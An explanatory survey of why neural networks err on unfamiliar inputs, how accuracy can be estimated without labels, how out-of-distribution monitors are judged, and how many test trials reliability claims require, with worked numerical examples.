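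A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. That score is usually lower for a new kind of object than for a familiar one. According to the familiarity hypothesis, this is because the features that normally raise the score are missing, not because any feature responds to the object's newness.

To test this, Dietterich and Guyer needed to know which features depended on the object, not just the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and set aside seven others. They blurred the objects in photographs but left the surroundings sharp. If a feature's activity changed, that feature had to depend at least partly on the object.

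Finally, they compared the scores of new objects with the average scores of known ones. The lowest top score for a new object fell about 7.5 points short. Features that support the chosen class and weaken when its object is blurred accounted for 6.2 points of the shortfall. Features that count against the class and strengthen when its object is blurred accounted for another 1.1. Across all 857 pictures of new objects, the supporting features accounted for almost all the variation in the top score.

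This breakdown of the network's own arithmetic is good evidence about where the lost points came from, but the researchers did not restore the missing features to see whether the score recovered.

Experiments did confirm two predictions. Blurring known objects made them much harder to distinguish from new ones by their top scores, and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. In another experiment, with ten known classes, training on 80 additional classes raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.89. We would expect the first result on almost any account in which the object contributes to the score. The second is more informative because it suggests that a richer set of features makes it easier to tell when the familiar ones are absent.

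### The drift towards a constant guess

Missing features explain a low score, but not which answer the network gives instead. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs tend to drift towards the best guess it could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the frequency of each class in the training data. The researchers trained a separate classifier to distinguish each test set from the training data. Across eight datasets of images and text, the more easily it could do so, the closer the original network's outputs usually were to this guess.

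A neural network adds constants called biases at each layer, whatever the input. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, the activity from unfamiliar inputs matched the later layers' weights less well, so the signal shrank as it passed through the network and the biases determined most of the output. When the researchers calculated the output with the signal in a late layer set to zero, it was close to the best single guess the network could make without seeing the input.

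Suppose 80% of a network's training images show cats and the rest show dogs. Without any signal, the biases favour "cat" by ln 4, or about 1.4 points, which gives "cat" a probability of 80%. A typical dog produces a signal of −5, so the total is −3.6 and the network gives "dog" a probability of 97%. If an unusual dog produces a signal of only −1, the signal still favours "dog" but is too weak to outweigh the biases, so the total is 0.4 and the network answers "cat" with 60% confidence.

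The evidence is weaker for one dataset, a collection of Amazon reviews. To strengthen the shift, the researchers kept only the new users' reviews that the network had misclassified. A network's outputs for misclassified reviews would probably be less confident than average even without a shift.

The best constant guess depends on the training objective, so engineers can choose an objective for which that guess is safe. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong label and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction of the reward for any label is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. This is lower than the 0 for declining, so a network that drifts towards this guess will decline to answer. These networks declined more often as the inputs became less familiar, whereas ordinary classifiers almost never did.

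The drift did not occur in every test. Adversarial pictures of handwritten digits produced stronger activity than ordinary ones throughout the network and moved its outputs away from the constant guess. This fits Gorton and Lewis's finding that attacks activate additional features.

The other exception occurred without an attack, in networks that estimated people's ages from photographs. Their estimates drifted towards the constant guess when the researchers blurred the faces, but rose instead when the researchers added random specks. Kang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an accidental corruption can also falsely activate a feature. This doesn't require overlapping directions, since the uneven texture really is in the picture.

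Extra and missing activity can both produce combinations of features that were rare in training. In *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, Shao, Song and Ermon (2020) fitted a simple probability model to the features of training images. Improbable combinations were more common among adversarial images, unfamiliar images and even the ordinary test images that the network misclassified. This finding is a correlation, because the researchers did not change any features to see whether the answers changed. It is consistent with errors from both extra and missing activity, but does not distinguish between them.

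### Why networks can still be confident

The drift towards a constant guess seems to contradict a proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. The proof applies to networks built from ReLU units, and it works as follows:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every class score is a linear function of the input.
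2. Multiply an input by a larger and larger number α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. Inside that region, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless two classes are tied for the fastest rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit.
4. The network's confidence depends on that gap, so it approaches 100%.

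For example, if two classes have scores of 0.3α and 0.2α, the network's confidence in the first class is 73% when α is 10 and 99.995% when α is 100. The argument holds for almost every starting input, even one that barely resembles the training data.

The proof concerns inputs that grow without limit, but pixels have a maximum brightness. A sketch is unfamiliar because of its content, and its pixel values are no larger than a photograph's can be. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis also assumes inputs of limited size, so the two results are compatible. When an input of ordinary size matches the network's weights poorly, its signal can fade, but a large enough input can produce a strong signal despite a poor match.

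Hein and colleagues' measurements on images lie between these extremes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on CIFAR-10 test images, between 73.8% and 80.0% on four other sets of images, and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but a complete drift to the constant guess would have lowered it to 10%.

Limiting brightness doesn't rule out extreme confidence either. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise, typically by a factor of about 8, until the CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident. When they brought such noise back within the permitted brightness range, the network was still more than 95% confident on nearly all of the resulting images. The drift is a tendency, and some valid images that look nothing like the training data don't show it.

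High confidence is also common when a new object closely resembles a known one. In Dietterich and Guyer's experiment, the new objects with the highest scores activated the supporting features more strongly than known objects did on average. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this the "familiarity trap". Training a network to be less confident on noise may not fix it. When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network this way, its average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, but its average confidence on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs from other classes, was still 76.4%.

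A familiar object can also hide an unfamiliar one. Dietterich and Guyer expect the top score to stay high when both appear in the same picture, because the familiar object still activates all its usual features.

### Two wrong answers from language models

Familiarity can also mislead language models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found directions in language models' activity that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a named person or thing. Researchers at Anthropic then traced how similar features affect the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models from 2024.

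In that model, a user's question activates "can't answer" features by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. The model therefore named basketball as Michael Jordan's sport but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they raised the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. Raising the unknown-name features, however, was not enough to make it decline the Jordan question.

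The same features help explain an error that the researchers did not induce. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the familiar-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly, the model eventually declined to answer.

These interventions show that the features influence whether the model answers or declines. But the researchers had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activity, so they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

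The familiar-name features may have worked correctly in the Karpathy case, since the name really was familiar. A familiar name usually comes with facts the model can recall, but here it did not. On this account, the features acted much like a shortcut, and the error came from their influence on the "can't answer" features.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, examined a simpler error in 2024. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, often answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Neurons associated with Bible verses and with the September 11 attacks were active while the model processed the question. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September, so both associations favour the wrong answer. When the researchers switched off these kinds of neurons, the model answered correctly.

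This is evidence that the neurons contributed to the error, but not that they respond only to verses and dates. It also doesn't show that overlapping directions interfered with each other. "9.11" can refer to a verse or a date, so features for those meanings could become active and outweigh the features for decimal numbers even if every feature had its own direction.

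## Can errors on unfamiliar inputs be predicted without labels?

When a hospital starts using a classifier on its own patients, the new images arrive without correct labels, so nobody can count the errors. Experts can label a sample, but this is slow and expensive, and the sample goes out of date if the patients change. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict errors from only the new inputs and the network's responses. Some methods estimate accuracy on a whole set of inputs, while others flag individual inputs that the network should not handle.

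### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is a network's average confidence, but networks are often too confident on unfamiliar inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count confident answers instead:

1. Run the network on labelled examples that come from the training distribution but played no part in training, and record its error rate.
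2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves the same share of these examples below it.
3. Run the network on the new, unlabelled inputs. The share below the threshold is the estimated error rate.

Suppose a network classifies seven of ten labelled images correctly, with confidences of 99, 97, 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 70, 60 and 55%. A threshold of 75% puts three images below it, matching the number of errors. On ten new images, the confidences are 98, 93, 88, 81, 77, 72, 66, 61, 58 and 52%. Five of these are below 75%, so the estimated accuracy is 50%, while average confidence has fallen only from 82% to 75%.

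The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Before making either estimate, Garg and colleagues rescaled the network's confidence to match its accuracy on the labelled examples. Their threshold applies to entropy, a measure of confidence that uses the probabilities of all the classes.

| Test data | Average confidence | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 2.9 |
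| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| 17 groups of living things, known subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 groups of living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| 26 groups of objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The threshold did better in every row, but its estimates were poor when the test images showed subtypes missing from the training data, for example when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others.

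Garg and colleagues also proved that the threshold estimates the error rate correctly in one of the easy shortcut tasks designed by Nagarajan and colleagues. Suppose a network computes its score by adding a stable cue to a shortcut of strength 1. The stable cue always points to the correct label, and its strength is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2. When the shortcut disagrees with the label, the network errs if the stable cue is weaker than 1, which happens in 40% of these cases. The score is also within 0.4 of zero in 40% of these cases (when the stable cue is between 0.6 and 1.4), but never when the shortcut agrees. The method therefore sets its threshold at 0.4, however often the shortcut disagrees. If disagreement rises from 5% to 50% of inputs, the true and estimated error rates both rise from 2% to 20%.

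The estimated total is right even though the threshold doesn't identify which cases are errors. It misses cases where the network is confident but wrong, such as when the stable cue is 0.3, and it wrongly counts cases where the network is unsure but right, such as when the cue is 1.3. These two kinds of case are equally common here, so they cancel out. If the stable cue's strength never exceeded 1.2 in the new data, 80% of the disagreeing cases would be errors but only 60% would be below the threshold, so the estimate would be too optimistic.

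### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compare several networks with one another. They found that when networks' accuracy on new data follows a straight line against their ordinary accuracy, the agreement between pairs of networks does too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. Anyone can measure agreement without labels, so they proposed this procedure:

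1. Take at least three networks, and measure the accuracy of each on labelled examples from the training distribution.
2. For every pair, measure how often the two networks give the same answer, first on those examples and then on the new inputs.
3. Convert the shares to the probit scale and fit a straight line that predicts agreement on the new inputs from ordinary agreement.
4. Apply this line to each network's ordinary accuracy to estimate its accuracy on the new inputs.

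For example, suppose one pair's agreement falls from 84.1% to 65.5%, and another's from 93.3% to 78.8%. On the probit scale, these are falls from 1.0 to 0.4 and from 1.5 to 0.8, so the line is

new = 0.8 × old − 0.4

A network with 97.7% accuracy on ordinary inputs scores 2.0 on this scale. It should then score 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.2 on the new inputs, which is 88.5% accuracy.

A refined version also uses each pair's agreement on the new inputs. The table compares this version's average error, in percentage points, with that of the confidence threshold.

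| New data | R² of the agreement line | Agreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Wildlife photographs, new cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

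The main advantage of agreement is that a low R² shows, before anyone has labelled a new image, that the estimate may be poor. However, a high R² does not guarantee a good estimate. On a second rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line had an R² of 0.996, but its slope was 0.84 and the slope of the accuracy line was 0.77. The estimates were off by 3.9 points on average.

The method can work with a single training run. Baek and colleagues saved copies of one ResNet-18 every five passes through the training data and treated these as the set of networks. The method's average error on the first rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set was then 2.2 points. But the slopes of the agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests, and the researchers did not explain why.

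### Why no method works for every shift

Both methods would miss a pure concept shift, such as a change in which articles count as local news. A network's answers, its confidence and its agreement with other networks would all stay the same, so neither estimate would change.

Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the distribution of the new inputs, one cannot determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on those inputs without an assumption that fixes P(y | x), the relation between inputs and labels in the new data.

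The problem remains even if we know the shift is one of two ordinary kinds. Suppose a clinic's classifier diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. In the training data, half the patients have flu, and fever occurs in 90% of those with flu and 30% of those without. The classifier's error rate is therefore 20%, and 60% of patients have a fever. After training, the share with a fever rises to 78%.

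If this is a label shift, flu has become more common but causes fever as often as before. For 78% of patients to have a fever, 80% must have flu. The classifier misses flu in 10% of these patients and wrongly diagnoses it in 30% of the others, so its error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

If the change is a covariate shift, the chance of flu is still 75% for a patient with a fever and 12.5% for a patient without one. The error rate is then 0.78 × 25% + 0.22 × 12.5% ≈ 22%.

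The classifier has become more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other, yet the unlabelled records look identical. Any method that uses only those records must give the same accuracy estimate for both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 4 points in one of them. Doctors might know from other evidence that a flu outbreak is under way, but no method could infer this from the records alone.

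### Unfamiliar inputs and misclassified inputs

An accuracy estimate doesn't tell a doctor which diagnoses to distrust. To flag those, engineers use a monitor, a program that accepts or rejects each input while the network is running. Researchers often judge monitors by how well they separate inputs like the training data from inputs unlike it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should instead be judged by how well they catch wrong answers, since that is their purpose.

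Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting errors, because a network gets some familiar inputs wrong and many unfamiliar ones right. Suppose it correctly classifies 95% of 1,000 ordinary images and 80% of 1,000 unusually bright ones. A monitor that rejected all the bright images and no others would catch 200 of the 250 errors, but it would miss the other 50 and reject 800 correct answers.

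Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect monitor. They used networks trained on three image collections and combined each collection with nine unfamiliar ones: three with new classes, three with changed brightness, blurring or coarser pixels, and three with adversarial examples. Using two architectures gave 54 tests. Even for new classes, where every answer on an unfamiliar image must be wrong, the perfect monitor missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests. Under the other two kinds of change, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

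There is also no agreed brightness at which a photograph counts as unfamiliar, whereas a labelled test shows whether an answer is wrong. The monitor that looks best can depend on whether the aim is to catch errors or to recognise unfamiliar images. When Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors, one called Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at recognising unfamiliar images.

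That monitor usually learns what is normal from all the training images, including those the network misclassifies. When they removed the misclassified images, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, and about 68% of its rejections were still justified.

### The same accuracy with a different detector score

Many detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski found that such measurements can depend heavily on the random numbers that set a network's starting weights. They trained the same ResNet ten times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned BERT eight times to sort news articles by topic. The table shows the difference between the best and worst detector AUCs across these runs.

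| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Classifier's accuracy | Range for nearest-neighbour distance | Range for confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | 92.7% ± 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 92.7% ± 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| News topics and technology news | 97.5% ± 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

On house numbers, the nearest-neighbour detector ranked anywhere from first to last of seven methods, depending on the network's random seed. In a large benchmark that Szyc and colleagues cite, the best method led the second by at most 0.025, so a lead of that size from a single network is weak evidence that one method is better. The sample of unfamiliar images mattered much less, as a detector's score usually varied by about 0.01 across a hundred random samples from the same collection.

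Szyc and colleagues suggest that the distance-based detectors vary because they estimate where each class lies in a space with thousands of dimensions from only a few thousand examples. A classifier only has to separate the classes, which it can do equally well with many arrangements of features. This explanation fits the image results, where confidence was much more stable than distance, better than the text results, where confidence varied most. Engineers therefore can't assume that either kind of detector is stable, and have to retest it whenever they retrain the network.

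### Changes that the features leave out

A detector that uses a network's features can also miss a change entirely. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) shows why, using an example with two input values, x₁ and x₂. In training, each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional noise. The best classifier uses x₁ and ignores x₂.

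The input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1,000 is about a thousand standard deviations from anything in training. But if the network's only feature is f(x) = x₁, its value is 1, which is ordinary for the training data. Any detector that uses only f(x) must therefore treat this input the same as x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse.

Whether the detector should raise an alarm depends on what x₂ is. Ignoring x₂ is correct if it is the temperature on a distant planet, but if it is a patient's blood measurement, such an extreme value might indicate a disease absent from the training data, and the sign of x₁ might no longer give the right diagnosis. The training labels can't distinguish these cases, because x₂ was irrelevant to every label. The example also shows a limit of basing detection on the familiarity hypothesis, since the familiar feature is fully present here.

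Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried to prevent feature collapse by penalizing the network during training when its output was too insensitive or too sensitive to changes in the input. Detection improved in their experiments, but they acknowledge that the penalty does not mathematically rule out collapse. Forcing a network to respond to irrelevant changes can also make it less accurate.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. Some measure uncertainty, but a network can be unsure whether a blurry animal is a cat or a dog even when both are familiar classes, and it can be confident about an object from a new class. Others measure distance in feature space, which is not the same as improbability under the training distribution. The paper concludes that larger models,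 more data and training on examples of unfamiliar inputs don't remove the mismatch, and that models of the input probabilities also have fundamental limits.

This objection is compatible with the one from Guérin and colleagues, but the two imply different treatment of the blurry animal. Rejecting it is a mistake if the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs, but may be sensible if the aim is to avoid wrong answers. Uncertainty can therefore be useful in a monitor even if it is a poor test of unfamiliarity.

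In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) examine how whole classes of input pass through a network. They multiply each connection's weight by the activity it receives and mark the connections whose contribution is large relative to the total reaching the next neuron. For each class, they record how often each connection is marked, then score how much these patterns differ between classes, where 0 means the patterns are identical.

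| Network | Untrained, photographs | Trained, photographs | Trained, artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.008 | 0.365 | 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.009 | 0.227 | 0.078 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.121 | 0.034 |

Training separated the classes, but the separation shrank by roughly two thirds or more on renditions of the same kinds of object. An InceptionV3 that had memorised randomly shuffled labels scored only 0.012 on photographs, so the measure also distinguishes learning from memorising. Three networks are too few to show whether the loss of separation predicts the loss of accuracy. The method compares classes, so it needs each image's label, and so far it covers only fully connected layers. Khaitan and Banerjee present it as a way to diagnose a network's internal structure, not as a replacement for detectors.

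### When language models guess

A language model can signal a likely error by declining to answer. The firm Artificial Analysis measures how reliably models do this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models must answer from memory, without search tools (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Scoring requires the correct answers, so the test can't estimate errors on new questions, but it does show how well a model's willingness to answer indicates that it knows the answer.

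Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions a model got wrong, out of those it either got wrong or declined. It leaves out correct answers, so it differs from the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 60 wrong and declines 40. Its rate is 60%. Another answers 300 correctly, gets 70 wrong and declines 630. Its rate is only 10%, although it gave more wrong answers.

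The most accurate models are not the ones that guess least when they don't know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate model on this test in November 2026, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it didn't get right.

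Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. These figures aren't comparable with those from before October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much. The very small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore also counts needless refusals. Among the small open models it tested, Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have, but also 36% of those it was expected to answer. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined.

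## What should a reliability test before deployment measure?

Any estimate of accuracy made without labels depends on an assumption about how the new inputs differ from the old ones. Engineers therefore need tests with known correct answers before they release a system, and the right test depends on what causes the errors. If the network relies on brittle features, engineers should change one cue at a time and see which changes produce wrong answers. If the errors come from a mismatch between datasets, they should draw test cases from the place where the system will work. If the errors come from the data and the training method together, they should train several networks and test each one on several datasets.

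### What each test misses

Networks A and B from the worked example show why none of these tests is enough alone. When the background and the bird disagree, A follows the background and B follows the bird. Suppose a wildlife service wants to use one of them in two places. In the marsh, fog reverses the object cue in 10% of images, but the background always agrees with the label. On the coast, the air is clear, but the background agrees with the label in only half the images.

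| | Error in the marsh | Error on the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0% | 50% |
| Network B | 10% | 0% |

If the service only tested cues, it might choose B, because reversing the background in a clear picture changes A's answer but not B's. Yet A performs better in the marsh. A cue test can reveal a weakness, but not how often it will matter. It also covers only the cues that someone thought to change. Few engineers would have thought to change the difference between the blue and green channels, which misled the cat-and-dog networks of Nagarajan and colleagues.

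If the service sampled images only from the marsh, A would make no errors however long the test ran, so the results would not show that A gets half the coastal images wrong.

Testing both networks in both places shows that the ranking reverses, but to choose between them the service also has to know how often it will use the classifier in each place. If a share s of the images comes from the coast, A's error rate is 50s% and B's is 10(1 − s)%. These are equal when s is one sixth, so A is the better choice only if less than a sixth of the images are coastal. No single test measures both the error rate under each condition and how often each condition occurs.

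### Networks with equal scores

Even a well-tested training procedure can produce networks that behave differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020) calls a procedure underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Training on Waterbirds without its 240 conflicting images is an extreme case of underspecification.

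D'Amour and colleagues look for this problem by training the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results on stress tests. They describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified test measures accuracy separately for each group of inputs, a shifted test uses data from another distribution, and a contrastive test changes one thing about an input to see whether the answer changes when it shouldn't.

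Networks with equal accuracy can still behave very differently, as did Miller and colleagues' tumour detectors and Szyc and colleagues' ten ResNets, which were trained identically except for their random seeds. Suppose one training run in five produces a network that fails a certain stress test. Five runs will include at least one failure 67% of the time, and 14 runs will do so 96% of the time. Engineers who trained only once would have an 80% chance of seeing a pass, and might wrongly expect the next retrained version to pass as well. Testing several runs shows how often the training procedure produces a failing network, but customers receive one particular network, so engineers also have to run the stress tests on that one.

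If engineers use stress results to choose the best of the 14 networks, they need new stress data to estimate how well it performs. Strictly, they can use a test set only once, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning*.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a network errs with probability p on each input, and the n test inputs are independent draws from the distribution it will meet in use. The probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a perfect score leaves plausible, we set this probability to 5%:

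(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n independent trials produces no errors, the error rate p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. If one error occurs, the bound rises to about 4.74/n, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 474,000 trials.

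A good network can easily fail such a test. A network that makes one error in 200,000 inputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to make only about one error in 2.8 million inputs.

The trials must also be independent. Neighbouring frames in a video of a car journey show nearly the same scene, so 300,000 frames from a hundred journeys provide far fewer than 300,000 independent trials.

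Like any test score, the bound on the error rate holds only for the distribution that supplied the test inputs. Suppose a network makes no errors on 300,000 daytime images, but 1% of the images in use show night scenes and it misclassifies a tenth of those. Its error rate in use is then at least 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the upper bound of 1 in 100,000 calculated from the test.

Random sampling is also a slow way to find rare problems. If one image in 10,000 shows snow, engineers need about 30,000 random images for a 95% chance of including at least one snowy scene. If the network always fails in snow, a stress test with a handful of snowy pictures would reveal it. Random sampling is still the better way to estimate how often known conditions occur.

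### The failure rates that other industries accept

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares neural networks with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for aircraft, cars and industrial equipment. Each level corresponds roughly to a tolerable failure rate. The last column of the table applies the 3/n rule to some of these rates.

| Standard and level | Tolerated rate | Failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence |
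|---|---|---|
| Aviation, level D | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours, or 4 months |
| Cars, level A (the lowest) | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million hours, or 340 years |
| Cars, level D (the highest) | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years |
| Aviation, level A (the highest) | 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |

A thousand cars driving at once could accumulate the 340 years in about four months. Testing alone is hopeless for the highest levels, and manufacturers also rely on design rules, reviews and backup systems. Lohn acknowledges that treating the levels as simple failure rates oversimplifies the standards, some of which reject such figures for software, but the figures still give a sense of scale.

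In 2020 the best ImageNet classifiers got more than 10% of images wrong, and more than 1% even when any of five guesses could count as correct. Equipment that people use only occasionally has its own scale, whose lowest level allows up to one failure in ten uses, and the classifiers reached only the bottom of that scale. Continuous use requires much higher accuracy. Lohn calculates that a camera system classifying ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, would need to be 99.999997% accurate to fail only once in 1,000 hours. Showing this would require about 108 million independent images classified without an error, according to the 3/n rule.

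This comparison treats every wrong label as a failure of the whole system, which is too strict if other parts can correct the label. The car standard lets engineers meet a high level by combining two independent components that each meet a lower one. Two components that each fail once in 1,000 uses will fail together once in a million uses if their failures are independent, but about once in 10,000 if a tenth of each component's failures coincide with the other's. The tight accuracy lines suggest that networks tend to misclassify the same images, so a second network is probably a poor backup for the first. A different sensor, such as lidar, is more promising.

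The car standard also requires less of a component if a driver can easily take over. A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs is useful in such a system, but Lohn points out that a sleeping passenger can't take over a car without a steering wheel. The designers of that car need to know how well the network performs on unfamiliar inputs.

Lohn degraded 1,000 ImageNet images in ten ways, each at ten strengths, and tested five standard networks on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually. InceptionV3 held up comparatively well against noise but did poorly when the images became brighter or darker. The older VGG-16 and VGG-19 handled changes in brightness comparatively well. A stress test that used only noise would therefore overstate InceptionV3's reliability.

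Lohn concludes that the networks are less brittle than their reputation suggests and that their performance declines in a way not starkly different from people's. But the study did not test people on these images, and its evidence from speech recognition is mixed. On clear recordings, a system called Deep Speech 2 got 5.2% of words wrong and people got 5.8% wrong. Real background noise roughly quadrupled the system's error rate, to 21.6%, and doubled people's, to 11.8%.

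For certification, Lohn proposes sorting inputs into levels, from familiar to very unfamiliar, estimating how often each level will occur, and setting an acceptable failure rate for each. This is close to what the wildlife service needed. Its weakness is that it relies on a single scale of unfamiliarity. In the image experiment, many small patches did more damage than one large patch covering the same area, so the amount of change was a poor guide to its effect.

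### What counts as an error

A test can't establish an error rate of 1 in 100,000 if its labels are wrong more often than that. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, a perfect network will appear to make about 300 errors in 300,000 trials.

ImageNet's labels are much worse than this. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 6% of the labels in its validation set, which researchers commonly use as the test set, are wrong. Many other labels are correct but incomplete. A photograph of a desk may show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, but ImageNet gives it only one label, so a network that correctly names another of these objects is marked wrong.

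In *When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, Vasudevan and colleagues (2022) examined every remaining mistake that a few of the best models made on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels. Nearly half of these answers turned out to be correct. However, about 40% were obviously wrong to the human reviewers, so better labels would not have removed the problem.

Rechecking only the apparent mistakes can only raise a network's score. But the network may also have learned the labellers' recurring mistakes and gained points for wrong answers that match wrong labels. Reviewers should therefore recheck a random sample of the answers marked correct too.

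Even a corrected count gives every error the same weight, so mistaking one breed of terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow. The car standard avoids this by rating a failure on how badly it could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. A reliability test could similarly report each kind of harmful error separately, with its own 3/n bound.

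### Does it help to know how the network works?

Philosophers disagree about whether a good test record is enough to justify relying on a network whose workings nobody understands, partly because claims that a system is "robust" are vague. According to Grote and colleagues, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) define robustness as a relation between a target, such as a network's accuracy, and a modifier, such as the hospital that supplies the images. The network is robust if its performance stays fairly stable while the modifier varies within a reasonable range. The range depends on the setting, and the acceptable loss of accuracy depends on how serious errors would be. A claim of robustness should therefore specify the target, the modifier, its range and the acceptable loss, so that engineers can test it, as in "this classifier's accuracy falls by less than two points across these six scanners".

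Computational reliabilism, an account that grew out of debates about computer simulations, holds that people may trust a model's output if the process that produced it has a history of correct results. The evidence for this includes formal checks, benchmark scores, tests under varied conditions, successful past use and expert judgement. People don't need to know how the model works internally. Grote and colleagues object that past use and expert judgement are good evidence only in a field with settled standards, which neural networks often disrupt. For instance, judges disagree about how much weight to give an algorithm's estimate of risk, so their acceptance of it is weak evidence that it is reliable.

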